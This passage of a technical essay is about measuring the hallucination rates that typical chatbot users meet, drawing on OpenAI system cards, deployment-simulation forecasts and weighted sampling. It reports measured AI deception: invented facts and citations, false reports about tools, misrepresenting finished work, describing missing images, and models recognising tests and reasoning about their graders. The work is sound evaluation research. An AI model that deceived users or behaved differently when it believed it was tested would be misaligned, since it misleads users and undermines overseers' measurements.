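On HalluHard's questions about legal cases, the same model with web search had a hallucination rate of 36%. HalluHard also counts true claims with the wrong source as hallucinations, but that alone can't explain a gap of more than 35 points. Many of the legal questions people ask ChatGPT are probably about leases, contracts and deadlines, which many web pages explain.

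These figures are all for models that reason before answering. In August 2025, OpenAI also reported results for gpt-5-main, the faster version. It made errors in 9.6% of claims and at least one major error in 11.6% of responses, more than twice the rates of gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI has since described the fast "Instant" line as ChatGPT's most-used model, so the figures for Thinking models probably understate the error rates most users encountered.

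### Live traffic beside difficult prompts

The GPT-5.2 card contains a rare comparison of the same models on ordinary traffic and difficult prompts, though it concerns deception. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. That includes invented facts and citations, as well as false reports about tools and promises to work in the background.

OpenAI measured deception in ordinary use by letting some users try GPT-5.2 before its release and running automated monitors on the model's reasoning in a large sample of those conversations. It also used prompts resembling past traffic that had led to deception, and several constructed tests. The table shows the percentage of deceptive responses.

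| Prompts | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Traffic like that which led to deception before | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| Questions about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Questions about a missing image, flexible format | 34.1 | 54.0 |
| Questions that need a broken browsing tool | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6 | 25.6 |

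GPT-5.2 was far less deceptive than GPT-5.1 in ordinary use, but much more likely to describe an image that wasn't there. OpenAI found that it did this partly because some prompts required a strict format, such as a single whole number, which left no room to say that the image was missing. A tester who used only the missing-image questions would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.2 was the more deceptive model for most users.

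The first two rows also show why no fixed factor can convert a rate on selected traffic into an ordinary rate. GPT-5.1's rate on the selected traffic was 1.5 times its ordinary rate, while GPT-5.2's was 3.4 times its ordinary rate.

### Conversations that users flagged

In March 2026, OpenAI began to emphasise relative improvements. Its *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes two internal tests, one on high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and finance, and the other on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The table shows how much lower GPT-5.3 Instant's hallucination rate was than earlier models' rates.

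| Prompts | Reduction with web (%) | Reduction without web (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes fields | 26.8 | 19.7 |
| Flagged conversations | 22.5 | 9.6 |

OpenAI gave no absolute rates, and its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has no section on hallucination. A reduction of 22.5% could mean a fall from 40% to 31% or from 4% to 3.1%, which would matter very differently to a user. Selection bias in favour of the new model could account for some of the 9.6%.

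OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) again uses flagged conversations. It reports whether the new response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the error that the user reported. A model that replaced every reported error with a new one would get a perfect score on the second measure and the worst possible score on the first.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, repeated reported errors much less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. The drop in reported errors is less impressive than the overall drop, because the selection guaranteed that an earlier model had made each reported error at least once but did not require that model to have made any others.

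GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow very little reasoning. OpenAI cautions against interpreting error rates on flagged conversations as production rates, which it expects to be much lower.

### A financial chatbot with a known denominator

A developer can work out an overall rate from flagged errors if it knows how many responses the reviewers checked. *K-FinHallu* (2026) introduces a hallucination test for Korean finance and also reports a field test of a deployed chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. Human assessors reviewed 2,265 responses and marked 960 as faulty. The faults included hallucinations, outdated source documents and answers that needed trimming. Experts then examined 434 of the 960 and confirmed that 224 of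 those (51.6%) were hallucinations.

Applying that share to all the faulty responses gives

(960/2,265) × (224/434) = 21.9%

as the share of all responses that contained a hallucination. The calculation assumes that the 434 were typical of the 960 and that the assessors missed no hallucinations in the other 1,305 responses. Without the first assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the unexamined faulty responses contained a hallucination, to 33%, if all of them did.

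The estimate applies to one service with specialised questions. The makers of the main *K-FinHallu* test planted equal proportions of each kind of error. They describe it as a controlled stress test because some kinds of error were more common than others in the real service.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

A sample of production traffic normally shows how a model behaved after its release. Williams and colleagues wanted to estimate this beforehand, and called their method *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

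1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each message and everything before it, which together form the *prefix*, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Grade the responses for each known kind, and use its frequency as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare.

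In terms of R(D), the method keeps the distribution of prompts from the old model's users and replaces only the model. It gives the right answer if people keep asking the same things and the new model behaves the same in the simulation as in the product.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all Thinking versions. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed or harmful content, and the other nine included lying about tools and showing awareness of being tested.

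The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the strictest test. The team publicly registered its first predictions in March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new predictions in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Over 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 times.

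The correlation makes the forecasts sound more precise than they are. Some behaviours were hundreds of times more common than others, so a method could correlate well just by separating common behaviours from rare ones. The correlation would be 1 even if every forecast were twice the true rate.

A developer may care more about whether a behaviour's rate will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are production conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

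All 13 cases concern disallowed content, such as hate or harassment, so they offer no direct evidence about hallucination. The team had no matching set of challenging prompts for hallucination. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so that set could not predict a change in either direction. Without the ties, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 for the challenging prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

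The simulation did less well against the assumption that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, it was closer in only 11 of 20 categories, and no better on average by the measure the team had registered. It did better where behaviour had changed a lot, and was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

### Forecasts for invented facts

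The table shows the five categories closest to false statements, as cases per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation's forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5. It implied that such cases would halve from GPT-5.2's actual rate, but they rose by a fifth. This category hurt the simulation's overall score more than any other, and without it the simulation would have beaten the no-change assumption on average. The most successful forecast was for lying about tools, which includes inventing search results. That rate tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of it.

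A copying error in the registered predictions gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which made the no-change assumption look much worse than it was. Williams and colleagues found and corrected the mistake, and reported that the correction had weakened their case.

The grader counts "fabricated facts" only when the model presents information as true although its own reasoning indicates that it is not, so honest mistakes are excluded. GPT-5.2 had 268 such cases per 100,000 responses, or about 0.3%. In the December card, 5.8% of responses had a major error, roughly 20 times that rate. The samples and graders differ, but the gap suggests that the model gives no sign of disbelieving most of the false statements users receive.

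OpenAI could forecast hallucination with the same method, since it already has a grader that checks facts on the web. OpenAI says the method could apply to any property of a deployed model.

### Where the errors came from

The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was calculator hacking, or using web search for arithmetic. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new responses to prefixes from its own traffic. The model and the prompts were the same as in production, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. They also compared these responses with GPT-5.4's simulated responses to prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, which isolates the effect of changes in what people asked. The simulation caused most of the large errors. If it had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about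 2.5.

The team suspects that the main fault was a difference in the software used to run the model, which it has since corrected. Tools are a harder problem because web pages change. A model that answers a news question weeks later may find better sources than the user's model could, or the page it needs may be gone.

Changes in what people asked had a smaller but not negligible effect. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted its models' instructions during those weeks, so changes in what people asked may not explain all of this variation. Still, a sample from a single week could give a misleading estimate of a model's usual rate.

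The new model writes only one response in each simulation, but the prefix can contain several earlier responses from the old model. If one of those contains an invented reference, the new model may repeat an error it would not have made on its own. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

For coding agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task, the team had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services. A judge then tried to tell the real transcript from the simulated one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

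### The forecasts for GPT-5.6

OpenAI simulated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on prefixes from the same source. If the simulation distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels out when the rates are compared. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent finished work about 30% less often.

OpenAI also forecast an increase in fabricated facts, but showed its size only in a chart. It did not consider the increase a serious risk, because the overall rate was very low and the grader for this category was known to have lower precision, meaning more of the cases it flags are false alarms.

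When a behaviour is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly distort its measured frequency. Suppose a model fabricates facts in 0.2% of responses, and a grader catches 90% of these but also flags 0.2% of sound responses. The measured rate will be 0.38%, and over half of the flagged responses will be sound. If the next model fabricates facts half as often, the measured rate will fall by only about a quarter. A grader that is almost always right can therefore hide most of a large improvement or deterioration.

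The forecast changes are also uncertain. OpenAI counted a change as significant if a difference that large had less than a 10% probability of occurring by chance, and did not adjust for testing many categories. With nine categories and no real changes, it should expect about one false positive. When it simulated GPT-5.5's own traffic, the median error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 1.5, much larger than the forecast 10% change in concealed uncertainty, so that change is credible only if most of the error cancels out.

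OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

### Whether models recognise a test

Models may behave differently if they can tell someone is testing them. To see how much different prompts look like tests, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from ordinary use or a test. Another monitor searched the original reasoning for *metagaming*, or thinking about how someone will grade or oversee the work. The figures are percentages of transcripts.

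| Source | Classed as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4 | 0.12 |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1 | 0.08 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 99.9 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, private questions | 98.9 | 0.8 |
| SWE-Bench, software tasks | 100 | 29 |
| Tests for scheming | 100 | 62 |

Most of the tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called "solution.py". In the real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests, people were often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

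None of these sets measures hallucination, but models can probably recognise a list of bare trivia questions as a test just as easily. This could raise the hallucination rate if a model expects the usual scoring and guesses more, as GPT-5-mini did when its instructions gave credit only for right answers. It could also lower the rate if the model expects a test of honesty and abstains more.

The effect on question sets may be small. The detector could identify almost every transcript when asked, but the model's written reasoning referred to grading in only about 1% of cases in the two question-answering sets. This is reassuring only to the extent that the reasoning shows what influences the model's answers. Production samples avoid most of the problem because they use real prompts, and this advantage is unrelated to how common each subject is.

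### What the samples leave out

OpenAI's samples cover only part of its traffic. For deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's own employees, the coding product Codex, and everything that reaches the models through other companies' software. They also had to leave out conversations with attached files. OpenAI excluded conversations with images or other media from its GPT-5.6 forecasts.

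These exclusions could change a hallucination rate in either direction. People who attach a report and ask for a summary give the model the facts it needs, which should make errors less likely. But a company's lawyers or engineers may ask harder questions than the average user. People with sensitive medical or legal problems may also be especially likely to refuse permission or use a temporary chat.

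The measured rate also depends on how developers sample messages. Drawing messages at random gives a user who sends 100 messages 100 times the weight of a user who sends one. This produces a rate per response, which could be quite different from the average user's rate if heavy users ask different things.

Outsiders can't check these results directly, because the conversations are private and OpenAI chooses the sample, runs the grader and reports the results. Public registration helps a little, since anyone can see what the team predicted for GPT-5.4 and when, but only OpenAI can see the traffic needed to test those predictions. An independent auditor with access to a random sample of conversations and the grader's verdicts could check the reported rates without making the conversations public.

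## Estimating the rate a typical user meets

People outside a company can estimate R(D) = Σ w_k r_k even though they can't draw a random sample of its private conversations. They run their own tests to measure r_k, the hallucination rate on each kind of prompt, and take w_k, each kind's share of real use, from published usage data. Developers can use the same method to learn more from a limited grading budget. Both groups must first decide which users' rate they want to estimate.

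### Average prompts and average users

Let n_u be the number of prompts that user u sends in a week, and R_u the hallucination rate on those prompts. For U users,

rate for the average prompt = Σ n_u R_u / Σ n_u

rate for the average user = Σ R_u / U

The typical-user rate, as defined earlier, is the rate for the average prompt. The median user is the one in the middle when users are ranked by R_u.

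Ten of 100 hypothetical users send 64 prompts each in a week and the other 90 send 4 each, for a total of 1,000 prompts. In the first column, the ten heavy users are lawyers with hard questions and a hallucination rate of 10%, and everyone else has a rate of 2%. In the second column, the heavy users mostly want emails rewritten, so their rate is 2% and everyone else's is 10%. The figures in both columns are percentages.

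| Target | Heavy users ask hard questions | Heavy users ask easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average prompt | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Average user | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| Median user | 2 | 10 |
| Heavy users only | 10 | 2 |

In real chat logs, a small number of users can account for many of the conversations. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT*, nearly 95% of the users in the enlarged WildChat had only one conversation, while 837 users had about 125,000 between them. Fiction makes up 34% of the conversations examined in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, but only 7.1% if only one conversation per user is counted.

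Heavy users also ask about different topics. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Programming made up 5.1% of conversations among people who used Copilot on 10 days or fewer and 8.9% among those who used it on 26 days or more. Travel made up 3.2% and 1.2%, respectively. WildChat's mix of topics is closer to that of Copilot's heavy users, so a test drawn from WildChat reflects heavy users more than typical ones.

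The choice of target also determines what an error bar means. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends treating a test's questions as random draws from a much larger population of questions. The standard error of a rate r measured on n independent questions is then √(r(1 − r)/n). In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of the second need wider intervals. According to NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

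In both papers, the larger population consists of questions like those in the test. A narrow interval around a HalluHard result therefore applies to other hard questions of the same sort. It doesn't account for how those questions differ from the ones people ask.

### What usage data show about the shares

The most detailed public figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which classified a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80%. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the separate shares from that research: about 29% for practical guidance, 24% for seeking information (up from 14%) and 24% for writing (down from 36%).

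OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* divides the same data by what the user wants. About 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to produce something, and 11% did neither. OpenAI now updates such figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 but excludes enterprise accounts and the coding product Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

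These shares differ between products and change over time. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five platforms, puts information seeking at 39.6% on average and 63.3% on Perplexity, which is built around search. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Bing Copilot tasks over six months of 2024, mainly because new users arrived with different habits. Individual users' habits also change. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task.

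All these categories describe a prompt's purpose rather than its difficulty, which is a bigger problem for estimating hallucination. "Seeking information" covers both a question about the capital of France and one about the length of a little-known river. None of these reports gives the share of prompts about long-tail topics, and the share with false premises is just as uncertain. Someone who needs those shares has to classify a sample of conversations, but public samples are old or unrepresentative.

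### A worked estimate

In *stratified sampling*, a tester divides prompts into kinds that don't overlap, tests each kind separately, and combines the results, weighting each by that kind's share of real use. This lets the tester oversample kinds that are rare but prone to error.

| Kind of question | Share of real use (%) | Prompts tested | Hallucinations | Rate (%) | Share × rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
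| Everyday writing and advice | 70 | 500 | 5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Common facts | 22 | 500 | 15 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Law and medicine | 6 | 500 | 50 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Obscure subjects | 2 | 500 | 200 | 40 | 0.80 |
| All | 100 | 2,000 | 270 | | 2.76 |

The weighted rate is 2.76%. Without weights, the same answers give a rate of 13.5% (270 errors in 2,000 answers), nearly five times as high. Questions about obscure subjects make up only 2% of use but produce more errors than any other kind.

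The standard error of the weighted rate is

SE = √(Σ w_k² r_k(1 − r_k)/n_k)

where n_k is the number of prompts tested of kind k. Here it is 0.37 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 2.76 ± 0.72, or 2.0% to 3.5%. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the everyday prompts, because they have such a large share and their rate depends on just five errors.

Intervals of this type rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many results roughly follow a bell curve. Five errors are too few for that approximation to be reliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of thousands of small tests, in which such intervals were usually too narrow. It recommends Wilson intervals, which stay accurate for small samples, or Bayesian ones. For this example, the Bayesian interval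 is about 2.3% to 3.8% if every rate from 0% to 100% is treated as equally likely for each kind at the start.

Testing 500 prompts of each kind gives the overall rate almost exactly the same standard error as a plain random sample of 2,000 would. But the random sample would include only about 40 obscure questions, leaving their rate uncertain by 15 points in either direction, compared with 4 points for 500 questions. To get the most precise overall rate from 2,000 prompts, the tester should make n_k proportional to w_k √(r_k(1 − r_k)). This gives about 1,032 everyday prompts, 556 on common facts, 267 on law and medicine and 145 on obscure subjects, and reduces the overall margin from 0.72 to 0.59 points. The tester needs rough rates from a pilot test to calculate these numbers.

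The interval doesn't account for error in the shares. If obscure subjects made up 5% of use instead of 2%, and everyday prompts three points less, the estimate would rise to 3.9%, outside the interval. Moving ten points of use from everyday prompts to common facts would raise the original estimate by only 0.2 points. So a small error in the share of obscure subjects, which usage reports don't measure, may affect the estimate more than the changes those reports track.

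A grader's mistakes need correcting too. If it catches a share c of hallucinations and wrongly flags a share f of sound answers, then

true rate = (measured rate − f)/(c − f)

If the grader catches 90% of hallucinations (c) and wrongly flags 0.5% of other answers (f), correcting for its errors lowers the rate for everyday prompts from 1% to 0.56% and raises the rate for obscure subjects from 40% to 44%. Graders may also be less reliable on some kinds of prompt than on others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore estimates the grader's error rates separately for each group before combining the results.

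### Weighting each prompt

The same estimate can be written prompt by prompt, which helps when a tester picks prompts with a continuous risk score instead of a few fixed kinds. As in importance sampling, prompt i gets a weight v_i, its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. Let y_i be 1 if the answer contains a hallucination and 0 if not. Then

R̂ = Σ v_i y_i / Σ v_i

In the example, each everyday prompt has a weight of 0.70/0.25 = 2.8 and each obscure one 0.02/0.25 = 0.08.

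The usual measure of how much information uneven weights lose is the *effective sample size*, (Σv)²/Σv², which equals the number of prompts when all weights are the same. It's about 920 for the example's 2,000 prompts. That figure is too low here because the formula assumes that results vary equally for all prompts, but the heavily weighted everyday answers are almost always right, so their results vary less. The stratified standard error accounts for this.

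Effective sample size is useful as a warning that a test has too few everyday questions. Suppose a test has 980 obscure questions and 20 everyday ones, and we weight its results to match a population where 98% of prompts are everyday. The effective sample size is 21, which is too small for any formula to give a precise rate for typical users.

Pinterest measures harmful content in this way every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to posts that break a rule. It is more likely to sample posts that have many views or that another model rates as risky, then divides each result by the post's chance of selection. A language model labels the posts, and staff check its labels against expert judgements. The resulting rates correlated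 only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is another reason not to estimate hallucination rates from the errors that users flag. A chatbot developer could copy most of this design, although checking a long answer for false claims is harder than checking whether a picture breaks a rule.

Weights can also be used to predict a model's score on new prompts from its results on old ones. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) did this for code-writing tests, with an average error as low as 0.9%. However, code is easy to grade, and the method still needs old prompts that resemble the new ones.

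Reweighting usually changes a model's score but doesn't always change which model comes first. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the 57 subjects of the academic test MMLU for 15 models, and the ranking stayed the same. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) scored 15 models on four mixes of questions. Qwen3-Next-80B beat the smaller Qwen3-30B on three of them, but on the mix based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, it scored 72.7% and Qwen3-30B scored 74.4%.

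The change can be much larger when the test is far from real use. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tests whether models can spot money laundering, using all the illicit cases but only some of the legitimate ones. The best score on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms fell from 50.6% to 0.25% when the results were weighted to match the full population, where false alarms are far more common. A different model ranked first after weighting.

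### Kinds of prompt that the test leaves out

A kind of prompt that had no chance of being selected can't be given a weight, because the formula would divide by zero. Weighting the remaining kinds so that their shares add up to 100% assumes that the missing prompts have the same average hallucination rate as the rest.

If the test left out obscure subjects, the example would give a rate of 1.96%/0.98 = 2.0%. Based on that data, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.96%, if the model never hallucinates on the missing 2% of prompts, to 3.96%, if it always does. If 20% of real prompts were missing, the range would be 20 points wide, and testing more prompts of the other kinds wouldn't narrow it.

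Testers can easily overlook the languages their questions leave out. OpenAI reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, so an English-only test misses most of what those users ask. Testers also miss part of what users ask if they remove conversations with attached files.

Dobi and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every post, including new ones with no risk score yet, a small minimum chance of selection. A chatbot tester could add a category for prompts that fit none of the named kinds and draw some prompts from it.

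### No failures in the sample

A rate of zero in the sample doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the *rule of three*. With no failures in 500 prompts, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.6%. The central-limit interval fails here because it would have zero width.

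In the example, everyday prompts are 70% of use, so a rate of 0.6% on them would still contribute up to 0.42 percentage points to the overall rate. Finding no errors on the most common kind of prompt can therefore leave more uncertainty in the overall rate than finding 200 errors on a rare kind.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what a test with no failures can establish about harmful outputs, and the same arithmetic applies to hallucinations. A clean test of 299 prompts rules out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence. But a clean test of 520 prompts barely distinguishes a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because that result is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty in comparing a model before and after further training. Two thousand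 runs of each version typically produced no failures, so they couldn't show whether the training had made failures rarer.

The rule of three also works for shares. If a random sample of 1,000 real prompts contains none about veterinary medicine, for example, that subject's share is probably below 0.3%. This applies to a subject chosen before looking at the sample. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops limits for the share of the largest category that a sample missed.

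### Several turns from one conversation

Responses in the same conversation aren't independent. They usually concern one subject, and a model may repeat an earlier false answer, as Fan and colleagues found with incorrect references. Ten responses from one conversation therefore give less information than ten from different conversations.

Miller corrects for this with a *clustered standard error*:

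SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (y_i − r)(y_j − r))

The sum includes every ordered pair of different responses from the same conversation. If errors tend to occur together, most of the sum comes from pairs where both responses are wrong or both are right, so the standard error is larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller's clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

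When all conversations have m responses and the correlation between errors in one conversation is ρ, correcting for that correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 400 conversations of five responses each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the 2,000 responses give about the same precision as 900 independent ones.

Real conversations vary a lot in length. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that ChatGPT conversations in the ShareChat collection had a mean of 7.5 exchanges and a median of 3, while those with Perplexity averaged 1.6. A tester could avoid clustering by grading one random response from each conversation, but would then have to weight each result by the number of responses in its conversation to recover the rate per response. Otherwise, a conversation of one response would count as much as a conversation of 50. When one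 person contributes several conversations, the tester should cluster the results by person.

### The chance of a false answer in a week

In mid-2025, ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion messages a day and had about 700 million weekly users, or about 25 messages per user per week. If 2.76% of answers contain a hallucination, as in the example, and errors are independent, someone who sends 25 prompts in a week has a 50% chance of getting at least one such answer. The sampling interval for the rate puts that chance between about 40% and 59%. The chance is 13% for someone who sends 5 prompts and 94% for someone who sends 100.

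Those figures assume that everyone sends the same mix of prompts. If nine users in ten had a rate of 1% and the tenth had a rate of 18.6%, the average would also be 2.76%. But if they each sent 25 prompts a week, only about 30% of them would get a false answer in a given week. Each of the nine would have a 22% chance of getting one, and the tenth would be almost certain to get at least one and would usually get several. Errors that cluster within conversations would lower the 30% further, because the same number of errors would fall in fewer weeks.

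### Weighting by harm

The average rate can be low even when the rate is high for people who ask about law or medicine. In the example, the overall rate is 2.76%, but the rate is 10% for a patient with a medical question or a tenant with a legal dispute.

Health questions are a small share of messages, but many users ask them. EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly* cites OpenAI data in which just over 5% of messages concern health, while about a quarter of weekly users send at least one such message each week. At 25 messages per user per week, those who ask about health would send about five messages about it. If 10% of answers were false and errors were independent, 41% of these users would get at least one false answer about health each week. In Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026), a quarter of the 3,488 US adults surveyed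 said they use chatbots to diagnose symptoms.

Whether real rates are that high depends on the product and the questions. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* found that 52 of 540 Microsoft Copilot answers about dietary supplements (9.6%) contained claims that the cited sources didn't support, though some of those claims could be true. But OpenAI's low rates for GPT-5.2 on real prompts about law suggest that people with ordinary legal questions may not face an unusually high rate. The argument is a good reason to measure the rates in these fields separately, but it doesn't show that they are high.

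Even at equal rates, false answers about law or medicine can do more damage than others. A tester can account for this by giving each kind of prompt a harm score h_k and calculating Σ w_k r_k h_k. If a false answer about law or medicine has a harm score of 20 and any other has a score of 1, these two subjects produce 22% of the false answers in the example but 85% of the expected harm.

The 20 is a judgement, and reasonable people would choose different numbers. The choice also depends on how likely users are to notice an error or act on it. But a comparison between models often doesn't need an exact score. Suppose a second model has rates of 0.5% on everyday prompts, 2% on common facts, 14% on law and medicine and 40% on obscure subjects. Its overall rate is 2.43%, lower than the first model's 2.76%. The first model still does less harm if a false answer about law or medicine is more than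 about 2.4 times as harmful as any other.
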